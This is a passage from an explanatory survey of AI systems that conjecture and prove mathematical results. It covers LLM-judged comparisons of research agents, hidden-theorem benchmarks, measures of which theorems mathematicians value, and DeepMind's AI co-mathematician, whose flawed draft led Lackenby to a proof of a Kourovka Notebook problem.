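| Ambition | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| Insight | 96 | 57 | 63% |
| Novelty | 59 | 43 | 58% |
| Clarity | 16 | 19 | 46% |
| Plausibility | 39 | 84 | 32% |

The overall row covers 90 judgements, of which 11 were ties. The other rows count the two orders separately, so each covers 180.

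If the judges had no preference, a split as uneven as 50 to 29 would come up about 2% of the time (p = 0.02). But that calculation treats the 79 choices as independent, and three models comparing the same pair are likely to make similar choices. Kambhamettu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with each seed paper as one unit. The graph's share was still 63%, but p rose to 0.13, which is weak evidence. For significance and plausibility taken separately, the same analysis gave p = 0.07.

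All three judges also received the same confirmed objections from the referees, with an instruction to treat them as established facts. Those objections could include the finding that a conjecture was routine, which, unlike a counterexample, is a matter of taste. One doubtful verdict from a referee could therefore have swayed all three judges.

In the only human check, the collaborating mathematician compared the conjectures for the 12 algebra papers without knowing which method had produced them, and preferred the graph's conjecture on 8. Random choices would favor the graph on at least 8 papers about one time in five. The mathematician agreed with the majority of the LLM judges on 9 papers, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The mathematician had written the seed papers, and so was well placed to tell a deep follow-up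 from a shallow one, but may also have been partial to ambitious extensions of that work. No human expert reviewed the conjectures in discrete mathematics, including the one about Nim.

### Which part of the method helped

The graph-building agents did better, but their choice of papers made little difference. Across the 30 seeds, the two kinds of agent opened 149 papers, and both kinds opened only 44 of them. To separate the effect of the reading from that of the graph, Kambhamettu and colleagues gave new agents fixed sets of papers. When every agent built a graph, the judges preferred conjectures from the graph agents' papers in 46% of comparisons and conjectures from the other agents' papers in 43%.

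Building a graph from the same papers may have made more of a difference. The judges preferred both versions of the graph-building agents to agents without a graph: the new version by 25 to 18, with 13 ties (p = 0.36), and the original by 29 to 16, with 11 ties (p = 0.07).

In a third experiment, on nine seed papers, agents received a finished graph that they could not edit. The full graph beat one with only the seed paper's theorems by 11 to 4, but it beat one with all the theorems and no arrows by only 6 to 4, with 8 ties. This is thin evidence for the arrows, which are the method's new idea. The referee judged none of the nine full-graph conjectures to be false, compared with 4 of the 18 from graphs whose arrows had no descriptions and were in some cases placed at random. That also favours the arrows, but if the kind of graph made no difference, all four false conjectures would still fall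 in the larger group about 17% of the time.

The benefit could also come from the discipline of keeping notes. In the first third of a run, graph-building agents spent 28% of their actions on the graph and 13% on computation, while the other agents spent 27% on computation. The graph-building agents also wrote their first draft later, on average 87% of the way through a run, compared with 82% for the other agents.

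### Why ambition costs plausibility

A broad conjecture can fail in more places than a narrow one. One alteration of one m-Wythoff game could refute the graph agent's conjecture, while a claim about rectangles in the ordinary game covers far fewer cases. A statement can't be more probable than one it implies. The judges' instructions defined ambition by how substantial a resolution would be, so a conjecture that nearly follows from known theorems is likely to score well on plausibility and badly on ambition.

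This makes it hard to use either score alone as a target. Kambhamettu and colleagues expect that a system rewarded only for provable conjectures would tend to propose routine consequences, and that one rewarded only for ambition would tend to propose implausible claims. How much risk is worth taking depends on how often ambitious conjectures turn out to be true or fail in an instructive way, and the study has no data on that. None of its conjectures had been proved, so the "plausibility" scores in the table are estimates by three language models.

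An agent that follows citations from a known theorem will also mostly find ways to extend that theorem, as Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge, and may miss connections between distant fields, such as the link between a knot's signature and its hyperbolic geometry. As a stronger test than any panel's preference, they suggest seeing whether mathematicians who work with such a graph find questions worth pursuing.

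Another way to find good questions is to look for ones that people have already asked. According to Kambhamettu and colleagues, *The problem is the problem*, a 2026 paper by Zeyu Zheng, Shengtong Zhang and others, describes a system that retrieves open problems from the mathematical literature and ranks them as candidates for models to attempt and experts to review. A published problem has at least one advantage over a new conjecture, since somebody has already wanted to know the answer, but this kind of system does not propose new questions.

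### Conjectures that people took up

Outside such experiments, several statements first proposed by a language model have since been proved. In the cases below, a person chose the question and the model conjectured an answer.

The best documented example comes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth. He was writing about a grid of m³ points, each with three whole-number coordinates from 0 to m − 1. Three arrows leave each point, each raising a different coordinate by 1, with m − 1 wrapping around to 0. Knuth wanted a general way to divide all the arrows into three closed tours, each visiting every point once. His friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for m from 4 to 16, but no general rule.

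Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) recounts its attempts, drawing on Stappers's record. Claude tried simple formulas, exhaustive search and random search, and at one point concluded that it needed "pure math". On the 30th attempt, it returned to a solution it had found earlier by computer and noticed that each choice in that solution depended on a single coordinate. It used this to write a general rule on the 31st attempt, about an hour into the session. Stappers tested the rule for every odd m from 3 to 101, and it worked each time.

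At that point the rule was a conjecture, and Knuth proved it. For the first tour, let s be the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m. The rule changes i so rarely that the tour covers all the points with i = 0 before moving on to i = 1. While i is 0, k has advanced two places each time s returns to 0. Steps of two around a circle of m places reach every place if m is odd, but only half if m is even. Similar arguments cover the other values of i and the other two tours. Knuth then counted the rules of the same general type and found exactly 760 that work for all odd m, including the one Claude found.

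Claude got stuck on even m, and other people continued with other models. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex produced an intricate rule for the even case. GPT-5.4 Pro then wrote *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* (2026), which covers every even m from 8 upwards. A later search with several agents found a much simpler rule. Mathematicians have also extended the question to a wider family of grids, in papers such as *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* (2026). Much of the credit for this later work belongs to Knuth's question, which mathematicians might have pursued no matter who solved the odd case.

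Textbook arguments suggest that a certain interaction among gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, cannot happen. Four physicists found special conditions under which it can, and calculated its strength by hand for up to six gluons, but the resulting expressions were very complicated. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, spotted a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model spent about 12 hours on the problem, reached the same formula and proved it. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that the physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution and checking the calculations by hand. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) announced a sequel less than three weeks later, but two of the sequel's authors had also written the first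 paper, so it is weak evidence of interest from other groups.

Schmitt (2025), in *Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves*, is unusually frank about a conjecture's value. Johannes Schmitt wanted a toy problem for OpenEvolve, a program that uses a language model to search for solutions. He chose a family of numbers from the geometry of curves. Each number depends on a list of exponents with a fixed total, and he asked which list makes the number largest. The model soon conjectured that the exponents should be as equal as possible. The simplest case has the formula

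(n − 3)! / (e₁! e₂! … eₙ!)

where n is the number of exponents and they add up to n − 3. For n = 5, the list 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 gives 1 and the more even list 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 gives 2. In harder cases there is no such formula.

Schmitt tested the conjecture by computer, and colleagues confirmed that they knew of no proof. He then submitted it to IMProofBench, a collection of research-level problems for testing AI systems, and several models proved it without help. GPT-5's proof varies two exponents while keeping their sum q fixed. Write S₀, S₁, …, S_q for the resulting numbers. This list is symmetric, and a standard theorem gives S_t² ≥ S_{t−1}S_{t+1}. Together these facts imply that the numbers never decrease towards the middle of the list, so if two exponents differ by at least 2, moving one unit from the larger to the smaller never reduces the result. Schmitt calls the conjecture a "natural guess"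 and thinks the theorem is arguably on the borderline of being notable enough to publish.

In other cases, the system produces the conjecture and the proof together. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported in April that algorithms sometimes formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with minimal human intervention. *Long runs of integers with small prime factors and the divisor function* (2026) describes a case from September in which Claude Fable 5.1 was given a theorem by Paul Erdős and three colleagues, and its proof, and asked for a better lower bound. The model replied with a stronger statement and a proof of it. The new bound was never an open conjecture, so it would fail the Birch test's third condition.

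## Judging conjectures against theorems that mathematicians already value

A panel can only estimate what a new conjecture is worth, whereas an established theorem already has a record of being valued. Somebody thought it worth proving, and others may since have named it, cited it or put it on a list. Two studies from 2026 use that record as a standard. The first hides a published theorem and asks a language model to conjecture it, and the second looks for measurable features that valued theorems share.

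### Recovering a hidden theorem

LaHue, Burr and colleagues (2026), in *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?*, took 61 main theorems from 12 papers in commutative algebra, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and statistics. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read each paper and collected everything relevant to each theorem, including its proof. It then rewrote this material under instructions to remove the theorem, the proof strategy and any formula that gave the result away. It could keep definitions, assumptions and examples that didn't reveal the result. The same model then wrote one conjecture from the redacted text, without access to the paper or web search.

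The redacted text has six parts. For each of the 61 theorems, the model wrote 13 conjectures: one from all six parts, six with one part missing, and six from a single part each. A second language model, Gemma-4-31B, compared each of the 793 conjectures with the hidden theorem and gave it two scores from 0 to 1. Alignment measures how well the conjecture agrees with the theorem. Quality measures whether the conjecture is clear, substantial, plausible and relevant, and leaves room for variants.

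With all six parts, mean alignment was 0.607 and mean quality was 0.931. The 0.607 is an average score, so it doesn't mean that the model recovered 61% of the theorems.

| Part of the redacted text | Alignment without this part | Alignment with only this part |
|---|---|---|
| General setting | 0.582 | 0.348 |
| Definitions and notation | 0.572 | 0.397 |
| Objects under study | 0.575 | 0.457 |
| Assumptions and restrictions | 0.520 | 0.348 |
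| Examples and auxiliary constructions | 0.579 | 0.270 |
| Suggested directions for generalizing | 0.641 | 0.266 |

Removing a single part made little difference because the others overlap with it. The largest drop, 0.087, came from removing the assumptions, and it was not quite significant after correcting for six comparisons (p = 0.055). LaHue and colleagues suggest that the model uses the objects to determine what to make a claim about, and the assumptions to narrow down which claim to make. Graffiti's bound α ≤ n/2 illustrates why assumptions could matter, since it is false without an extra assumption about the graph.

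The quality scores hardly changed. Conjectures written from the examples and auxiliary constructions alone had a mean alignment of 0.270 but a mean quality of 0.844, so the model could write a respectable-looking statement from almost any fragment. The quality scores are less reliable than the alignment scores. When GPT-5-mini rescored some of the conjectures, its agreement with Gemma was 0.73 for alignment and only 0.21 for quality, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. One mathematician rated the quality of 15 other conjectures, and Gemma's scores were on average 0.16 higher than the mathematician's.

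### How much the prompt gives away

LaHue and colleagues illustrate the test with a theorem from Grimpen, Orth and Stefanou (2026), in *Relative Gröbner bases of modules and applications in persistence theory*. Different systems of equations can be equivalent. For example, the system x + y = 3, x − y = 1 reduces by elimination to x = 2, y = 1, and so does the system 2x = 4, x + y = 3. A reduced Gröbner basis is the corresponding simplified form for a system of polynomial equations. Once an order for the terms is fixed, fully simplifying the same system always gives the same basis.

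Grimpen and colleagues study a relative version, in which V is a collection of polynomial expressions and everything in a smaller collection U within V counts as zero. Their theorem states that V has a unique reduced Gröbner basis relative to U. The model conjectured the same result, that such a basis exists and any two are equal.

The paper appeared in March 2026, after the model's reported training cutoff, so the model probably had not memorized the theorem. But the redaction rules leave definitions in, and the definition of "reduced" supplies most of the uniqueness proof. It requires that the leading term of each basis element have coefficient 1 and that no other term of the element be the leading term of anything in V. To prove uniqueness, suppose two bases both satisfy this, and subtract an element of one from the element of the other with the same leading term. The leading terms cancel.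 The difference is still in V, but none of its remaining terms can be the leading term of an element of V, so the difference must be zero.

The conjecture uses the term "reduced relative Gröbner basis" without defining it, which suggests that the prompt supplied the notion. Grimpen and colleagues also credit the original uniqueness theorem to Bruno Buchberger and an earlier relative version to Hashemi, Orth and Seiler, so the model had precedents to follow. Anyone who knew them and read the new definition would probably guess the theorem. The human authors had already done the harder part, which was to see that the wider setting deserved its own theory. A similar caveat applies to the system in *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025), which rediscovered a research-level theorem. The paper concedes that the statements it highlights were "relatively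 natural to conjecture".

The Gröbner prompt was probably not unusual. An audit of all 61 redacted texts flagged 58 for at least one possible hint. The most common concern, 40% of those recorded, was that the text still revealed the structure of a proof, algorithm or construction. Another 21% were about hints that the result was an equality, an equivalence or something similar. The team softened the wording and kept all 61 texts. No audit summary reported that a full theorem statement remained.

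A second audit covered the suggested directions for generalizing, which DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written itself. In 12 of the 61 texts, rephrasing a suggested question as a statement would roughly reconstruct the theorem, and in another 24 the suggestions strongly hinted at it. Yet alignment scores were slightly higher without the suggestions, which were also the least useful of the six parts on their own. Either the model made little use of the hints, or the other five parts already contained as much information.

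### Memory and looser targets

A model may also remember a theorem instead of inferring it. *Conjecturing* (2025) reports a sign of such contamination in its own benchmark. Some outputs used the function name IsMagicSquare, which appears only in the benchmark's answer key.

To look for memory effects, LaHue and colleagues compared four papers posted after the model's reported cutoff with eight earlier ones. With the full text, alignment was similar for the newer papers (0.630) and the older ones (0.619). Removing one part of the text lowered alignment by an average of 0.083 for the newer papers and by almost nothing for the older ones. This could happen if the model filled gaps in the older papers from memory, but with so few papers the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The cutoff date is also uncertain because it comes from a third party's documentation.

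Other tests avoid using the hidden paper's setup. In *MECA*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose 20 papers from after 2023 and, for each one, gave their system anonymized summaries of seven pre-2024 papers. The system, MECA, develops a conjecture and partial arguments for or against it. It could submit up to three conjectures per case, and an evaluator scored the closest match out of 100. MECA averaged 69.0, against 48.0 for a simpler routine that drafted a conjecture and revised it five times. It earned 18 of 20 points for the right setting and 21 of 30 for the main conclusion, but only 6 of 15 for where the result stops holding. The summaries still contain a hint, since the researchers chose the seven papers to suit a theorem they already knew. A model trained on the later papers would have a further advantage.

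*COMPOSE* (Busbib and Werman, 2026) sets a looser target. Its model uses networks of citations and theorem dependencies to predict a claim that a future paper might make. According to the project page, the test is whether a search with that claim finds the real later paper among 47,000. A claim could pass because it is on the right topic, even if it is false or much weaker than the paper's theorem.

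### Good conjectures that miss the target

Even a test without leaks would favour the answer somebody happened to publish. Suppose the hidden theorem were the one about altered positions in ordinary Wythoff Nim, and a model proposed the broader conjecture about every m-Wythoff game. If true, the broader statement would arguably be worth more, but it would match the hidden theorem less closely.

The scoring instructions in the study by LaHue and colleagues make part of this penalty explicit. Under them, an interesting extension of the hidden theorem can earn full marks for quality, but a substantial conjecture that is very different from the theorem should often get about 0.5 because it is hard to evaluate with confidence. GLM-5.1, which the team also tried as an alignment judge, was stricter and often objected to claims merely because the hidden theorem did not contain them. A high score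 is therefore some evidence that a model can find a claim worth proving, if the prompt has not given it away, but a low score is poor evidence that the conjecture is bad.

LaHue and colleagues accept much of this. They describe their task as narrower than open-ended discovery and state that neither score establishes truth or novelty. For future work, they suggest sorting conjectures by whether they are equivalent to the hidden theorem, a special case of it, a generalization of it, or a different result. They also propose proof attempts, searches for counterexamples, and reviews by experts who have not seen the hidden theorem.

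Long and colleagues have already submitted 100 of MECA's conjectures to an automated prover, with a limit of five hours each. It proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. This test needs no hidden theorem, so it does not penalize unexpected ideas, but it does not show whether anyone would want the 35 new theorems.

### What valued theorems have in common

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, starts from the choices mathematicians have already made. An evaluator is a person or group that singles out some theorems, for example by putting them on a list. A feature is a number that a computer can calculate for each theorem, such as the length of its statement. Each evaluator has a weight for each feature, which represents how much that feature counts in its choices. A theorem's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The shared weights are the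 average of the individual evaluators' weights, up to scale.

This invented example uses two features of a theorem. Depth is the length of the longest chain of earlier results leading to the theorem, and the ratio is the length of its proof divided by the length of its statement. Both are expressed as percentiles, so 80 means higher than 80% of comparable theorems. One evaluator gives depth a weight of 0.8 and the ratio a weight of 0.6. A second evaluator reverses these weights, so both shared weights are 0.7. The first evaluator has singled out theorems A and B.

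| Theorem | Depth | Ratio | Singled out | Score, own weights | Score, shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | Yes | 100 | 98 |
| B | 90 | 40 | Yes | 96 | 91 |
| C | 50 | 85 | No | 91 | 94.5 |
| D | 40 | 50 | No | 62 | 63 |
| E | 20 | 30 | No | 34 | 35 |

The measure of success is the AUROC, the proportion of pairs in which a singled-out theorem scores higher than one that the evaluator passed over. There are six such pairs here. The evaluator's own weights order all six correctly, for an AUROC of 1. The shared weights put C above B, so they get five out of six, or 0.83. Random guessing would average 0.5. The part of the signal that the shared weights keep is therefore

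(0.83 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 67%

Gangloff applied this method to about 237,000 theorems in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, using three labels to represent the evaluators' choices. "Marked" covers 3,205 theorems listed as main results in their own file's documentation. "Listed" covers theorems on four curated lists, including a well-known list of 100 theorems and an undergraduate curriculum. "Named" covers 1,684 theorems, such as Fermat's little theorem, that a code comment refers to by name. The AUROCs compare theorems only within the same branch of mathematics.

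| What the prediction uses | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of proof length to statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Depth | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All features of the statement | 0.674 | 0.800 | 0.793 |
| All features of the statement and proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| LLM judge, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All features plus the judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

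No single number does as well as the combination. Gangloff notes that some systems select theorems only by the ratio of proof length to statement length, on the idea that a short statement with a long proof contains a lot of mathematics. But a routine calculation can also need a long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines. The ratio also depends on which proof is used. The result that d(n) leaves remainder 1 when divided by 6 would score higher with a proof that checks all six remainders of n than with the shorter proof that explains why the result holds.

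Novelty and usefulness to a machine have similar weaknesses, because a dull generalization can be new and a restatement can shorten many proofs without adding a new fact. The system in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) searches for its own scoring rule instead of using one that a person wrote. By Gangloff's account, it keeps the rules that lead it to discover more concepts. The standard is therefore still a single quantity, and nobody has compared it with mathematicians' choices.

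The judge in the table is Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024, which rated how significant working mathematicians would consider each statement, with theorem names hidden. The features scored higher than the judge on all three labels, but they also included information from the proofs. In a comparison on about 24,000 theorems where the judge was also given the proofs, the two methods tied on Marked and Named, and the judge scored 0.045 higher on Listed. Gangloff attributes that lead to the judge's knowledge of the canon, meaning the results that mathematicians teach, survey and treat as landmarks. A judge would lose this advantage on new conjectures, since they aren't part of the canon.

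The shared weights reach AUROCs of 0.758, 0.829 and 0.822, which is 91%, 99% and 98% of the signal. They favour long proofs of short statements, deep chains of earlier results, and proofs that draw on several branches. The three labels have very few theorems in common, so overlap doesn't explain the agreement. Giving each branch of mathematics its own weights did not improve the predictions, which is surprising if algebraists and probabilists value different things.

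These percentages probably overstate the agreement, since the shared weights were fitted partly to the choices they then predict. Weights trained only on Named give 0.706 on Marked, which is 73% of the signal by the same formula. On the 100-theorem list in Metamath, another library of formal proofs, Mathlib's weights did almost as well as weights fitted there (0.769 against 0.778). But they did worse than chance on Metamath results with names that don't come from people. Most of these results are elementary laws, such as the commutative law.

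### Scoring a conjecture before it has a proof

Depth and the proof-to-statement ratio are among the strongest features, and an unproved conjecture has neither. Using only the statement lowers the AUROC in Mathlib from 0.783 to 0.674 for main results, but only to about 0.8 for listed and named theorems. Part of the remaining performance may be due to fame. A listed theorem's statement was less surprising to a language model than an unlisted one's in about 70% of pairs, perhaps because famous statements are common in training text. A new conjecture lacks this familiarity, and the shared weights give more surprising statements lower scores.

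In ordinary papers, a result's statement is a much weaker guide to whether mathematicians value it. Gangloff tried to predict which results in about 20,000 papers from 2010 to 2018 were stated in the paper's introduction. Features of the statement reached an AUROC of 0.529, barely better than guessing. The LLM judge reached 0.669 from the same statements, and adding the features did not help. For a conjecture in ordinary mathematical prose, the judge is therefore better than the features, but far from reliable.

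Memorization of the papers doesn't seem to explain the judge's result. Both the judge and the features did slightly better on 1,418 papers posted after the study's language models were released than on older papers from the same fields. Gangloff attributes the difference to the older papers' source files being less complete.

Anyone forming a conjecture also has to choose between close variants, such as the claim that a number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 6 and the weaker claim that it leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. A test of this choice used 1,467 theorems that mathematicians value. A language model wrote special cases, weaker versions, generalizations and trivial variants of these theorems, and only the variants that a prover could prove were kept. With the trivial variants removed, Gangloff's method ranked the real theorem first in 62% of the groups of theorems and their variants,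 compared with 45% for the judge and 26% for a random choice.

Most of that success came from information leaked by the text before the theorem in its file, which people write to lead up to the theorem. One feature measures how surprising a statement is after this text. By that measure, the real theorem was less surprising than an ordinary lemma from the same file in 70% of pairs, but in only 54% when each statement was scored after its own preceding text. Without the features that use this text, and with trivial variants back in the groups, the method ranked the real theorem first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for a random choice. This small gain did not carry over to kinds of variant absent from the method's training. Hidden-theorem tests have the same weakness when the prompt summarizes text written to prepare a reader for a known result.

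The data in both studies also include only statements that turned out to be true, so they cannot show why some failed conjectures are instructive, such as the first inequality about knots.

Past choices may also be a poor guide to ideas that change a field. Gangloff acknowledges that some results are recognised only after a later development reveals their value, and that the people who write lists and introductions may be more conservative than mathematicians in general. In Gangloff's view, the method measures what a community treats as interesting at a particular time, not an absolute standard. In its defence, the method uses a large number of decisions that mathematicians made without a researcher's prompting, whereas surveys are small and depend on the questions asked.

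Predictions of later choices give some support to both the method and the worry. Models trained on the features, using Mathlib's lists from four past dates, predicted which theorems curators would add later, with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.85. But most of these theorems were already classics outside Mathlib. Predicting which results in a paper other authors would later cite by number is closer to predicting influence on research. On that task, the features reached an AUROC of only 0.569 and the judge 0.591. Together they reached 0.601, less than the 0.625 from knowing whether a result was a theorem or a lemma and whether it appeared in the paper's introduction.

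New definitions are even harder to judge. In identifying Mathlib's main definitions, features of the definition itself gave an AUROC of 0.609, the judge 0.549, and later use 0.677. Once Gangloff accounted for how often people already used a definition, its form added nothing to predictions of how often they would use it later. This matters for conjectures that depend on a new concept, such as the knot conjecture, which relied on the natural slope. Gangloff recommends that a system keep a new definition provisionally, try to state and prove results with it, and judge it by how useful it turns out to be.

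## The AI co-mathematician: proof ideas in work with mathematicians

In May 2026, Zheng and colleagues described Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician. A mathematician completed a proof using an idea from an attempt that the system had marked as wrong.

### How the system works

The system runs on Gemini 3.1 models that had no special training. DeepMind added the harness, which borrows many of its methods from software engineering.

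Zheng and colleagues use a variant of the moving sofa problem as an example. It asks for the largest flat shape that can slide around both a left-hand and a right-hand corner in a corridor. The user uploads a paper and asks for upper bounds on the area. Before starting work, the coordinating agent replies that two variants are still open, and asks which one the user means and whether any new bound would do. It then drafts a research question and goals, which the user edits and approves.

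Each goal goes to a workstream, a separate line of work with its own managing agent. In the example, one workstream searches the literature, a second writes and tests the code, and a third runs the search once the code is ready. Managing agents can pass hard proofs to Gemini Deep Think, a more powerful reasoning system. Meanwhile, the user can read progress reports and send new instructions.

Fixed rules are meant to stop agents from declaring success too early. A coding agent cannot mark its program as finished until the tests pass and a reviewer agent accepts them. Each workstream must also write a report, which several reviewer agents must all approve. If they don't, the workstream can refer the problem to the coordinator, and the user sees the report with a prominent warning. When the sofa search proves too slow, the coordinator asks the user for a better way to narrow it down. The system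 keeps the failed version so that agents can consult it in later attempts.

The result is a working paper with margin notes that show where a claim came from, such as a cited article or the user's own suggestion, and mark passages where the review stalled. The proofs are informal and no proof checker verifies them, so approval means only that other language models found no error.

### A problem from the Kourovka Notebook

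In Problem 21.10 of the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of unsolved problems about groups, Y. Barnea asks whether every finite group has a just finite presentation. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations and reflections of a square. A presentation describes a group by its generators, which combine to give every operation, and its relations, which are equations the generators satisfy. A presentation of a finite group is just finite if removing any one relation makes the group infinite.

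Lackenby (2026), in *Every finite group admits a just finite presentation*, gives the square as an example. Let σ be a quarter turn, τ a reflection and 1 the operation of doing nothing. Three relations describe the eight symmetries:

σ⁴ = 1, τ² = 1, τ⁻¹στ = σ⁻¹

The third relation means that reflecting, turning and reflecting back gives a turn in the opposite direction. The presentation is just finite because removing any one relation makes the group infinite. The powers of σ are all different without the first relation, as are the powers of τ without the second and the powers of στ without the third.

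Replacing σ⁻¹ with σ³ in the third relation doesn't change the group, because three quarter turns one way equal one quarter turn the other way. But without the first relation, applying the third one twice gives σ = σ⁹, so σ⁸ = 1 and the group has only 16 elements. This presentation therefore fails to be just finite. Since a group has many presentations, one failure doesn't settle Barnea's question.

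Marc Lackenby, one of the two topologists in DeepMind's knot study, typed the problem into the system. It confirmed the problem's meaning and opened two workstreams, one to prove the statement and one to disprove it. In the workstream that led to the proof, a coding agent found two presentations that are not just finite, and the managing agent worked out how to make more. The managing agent recognized that these did not refute the statement and was ready to stop with a sharper conjecture. But during the review, a reviewer agent found a way to prove the original statement, and the workstream switched to writing up the proof. A reviewer agent then found a flaw that the system could not repair, so Lackenby received a draft marked as incorrect.

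He read it anyway and found what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy". He saw from the reviewer's objection where the problem was and realized he could fix it.

The strategy starts from any presentation of the group in which no relation is redundant. Each relation has the form r = 1, where r is a product of generators. For each one, add a new generator b and replace r = 1 with two relations:

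r⁻¹br = b² and b⁻¹rb = r²

Together these force r and b to equal 1, as B. H. Neumann showed in 1954. This follows from computing r⁻¹b⁻¹rb in two ways. By the second relation, the last three factors equal r², so the product is r. By the first, the first three factors equal b⁻², so the product is also b⁻¹. Hence r = b⁻¹, so r and b commute and r⁻¹br = b. The first relation then becomes b = b², so b = 1 and r = 1. The new presentation therefore describes the same group as the old one.

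Either relation alone is much weaker. If only the second remains, r = 1 satisfies it for any b, so the powers of b can all be different and the group is infinite. If only the first remains, r no longer has to equal 1. Let H be the group that the original presentation gives without r = 1. The new group joins H to a second group, generated by r and b, that overlaps H in the powers of r. If both groups have elements outside the overlap, alternately multiplying such elements from each gives longer and longer products that never repeat, so the new group is infinite. The second group always has such elements, and H does too unless all its elements are powers of r.

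The system could not handle that exception, and the construction can fail there. For example, the relations x² = 1 and x³ = 1 describe the group with one element. If r = x³, applying the construction and then removing the relation b⁻¹rb = r² leaves a group with six elements.

The published proof treats cyclic groups, those generated by a single element, separately. They are easy for Barnea's question, since xⁿ = 1 is a just finite presentation on its own. If H contains only powers of r, then both H and the original group are cyclic, so the exception cannot arise for a noncyclic group. In fact, it arises only for the group with one element, because restoring r = 1 turns every power of r into 1.

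| Contribution | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The question | Barnea; Lackenby chose to try it |
| The pair of relations that force r = b = 1 | Neumann's 1954 paper |
| The method for proving the statement | A reviewer agent, followed up by its workstream |
| Finding the gap | A reviewer agent |
| Filling the gap | Lackenby |
| First full write-up | The system, with Lackenby's edits |
| Generalization beyond finite groups | Lackenby, then the paper's referee |

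Lackenby noticed that the proof gives more than Barnea had asked for. Any finite group acting on a tree, which is a connected network without loops, must leave some point fixed. Removing any relation from the new presentation gives a group that can act on a tree without a fixed point, which is stronger than being infinite. This let him extend the theorem to infinite groups that share the fixed-point property. The referee extended it further, to solvable groups among others. The construction produces five generators and six relations when applied to the σ³ version of the square's presentation, although two generators are enough for that group. Lackenby also asks whether every non-cyclic finite group has a just finite presentation with as few generators as possible.

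This exchange looks like collaboration. The system supplied an idea that led Lackenby to change his plans, then confirmed his repair and wrote it up. Zheng and colleagues call the back-and-forth crucial to the result, but that is harder to establish from one run, since the gap was narrow and the system might have closed it without him on a second attempt.

### Two other early users

Gergely Bérczi prepared more beforehand. He was studying coefficients from enumerative geometry, which counts geometric figures that meet given conditions. The conjectures were that these coefficients are positive and log-concave, meaning that the square of each is at least the product of its two neighbours. He had already tried AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that uses a language model to improve programs step by step. It failed on the harder cases, but its output hinted at a formula that would build each case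 from earlier ones. Bérczi gave the co-mathematician a short note containing this hint, the background and known methods.

One workstream began by computing examples, which showed that the conjecture was false for n = 1 and n = 2 and that the planned proof would not work. The conjecture still seemed to hold for larger n. Deep Think proposed a different strategy for the corrected statement, and the reviewer agents accepted it. A second workstream produced a proof of another conjecture. Human review was still under way when Zheng and colleagues published their account.

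Bérczi and Fehér (2026), in *Positivity in classical enumerative geometry*, credit the system with turning the structure suggested by AlphaEvolve into rigorous arguments. One argument expresses a difficult family of coefficients in terms of simpler coefficients already known to be positive. Another reduces the log-concavity inequalities to a finite list that one can check exactly. A follow-up from November, *Positivity and uniform log-concavity for rank-two Chern coefficients* (2026), cites a publicly posted proof by S. Patel that covers every value of the index in a positivity conjecture.

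Semon Rezchikov brought a technical subproblem from his own research, about small changes to transformations that arise in classical mechanics. He supplied papers and discussed the problem with the coordinator until they had a precise statement. An agent searched the literature for standard techniques and pitfalls, and Deep Think then proved a key lemma that essentially settled the question. The proof held up when checked carefully. Other AI systems had failed on the same prompt, but Zheng and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, since nobody ran repeated trials under controlled conditions.

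Rezchikov also valued the system's help in finding out quickly that another approach did not seem to work. "I could have easily spent a week dreaming about what was there," he said. A count of theorems proved would not include the time saved, though the week is his own estimate.

### Other ways of dividing the work

*AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) describes an earlier collaboration in which people did more of the planning. The system, AIM, has one agent that proposes intermediate results with proofs, several that check them, and one that makes corrections. AIM treats a proof as wrong if any checker rejects it.

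The problem concerned an elastic material containing a regular grid of tiny fluid pockets. As the grid spacing ε shrinks, the material behaves more like a uniform one. The task was to find the equation for the uniform material and prove how quickly the solutions for the two materials approach each other. AIM had tried this alone and left a substantial gap, so the researchers split the problem into six parts.

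| Part | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Expanding the equations at two scales | People; AIM made errors in the algebra |
| Deriving the equation for the uniform material | People; AIM rarely got it right |
| Showing that this equation has exactly one solution | AIM found suitable theorems; people refined the details |
| Proving a basic property of the equation, ellipticity | AIM gave a nearly complete proof; people also derived it by hand |
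| Bounding the error | AIM drafted it; people broke it into pieces and refined the proof |
| Showing that solutions on a single grid cell are smooth enough | AIM proposed the statement and, with guidance, proved it |

The result is a 17-page proof that the error is at most a constant times √ε, so a grid 100 times finer reduces the bound by a factor of ten.

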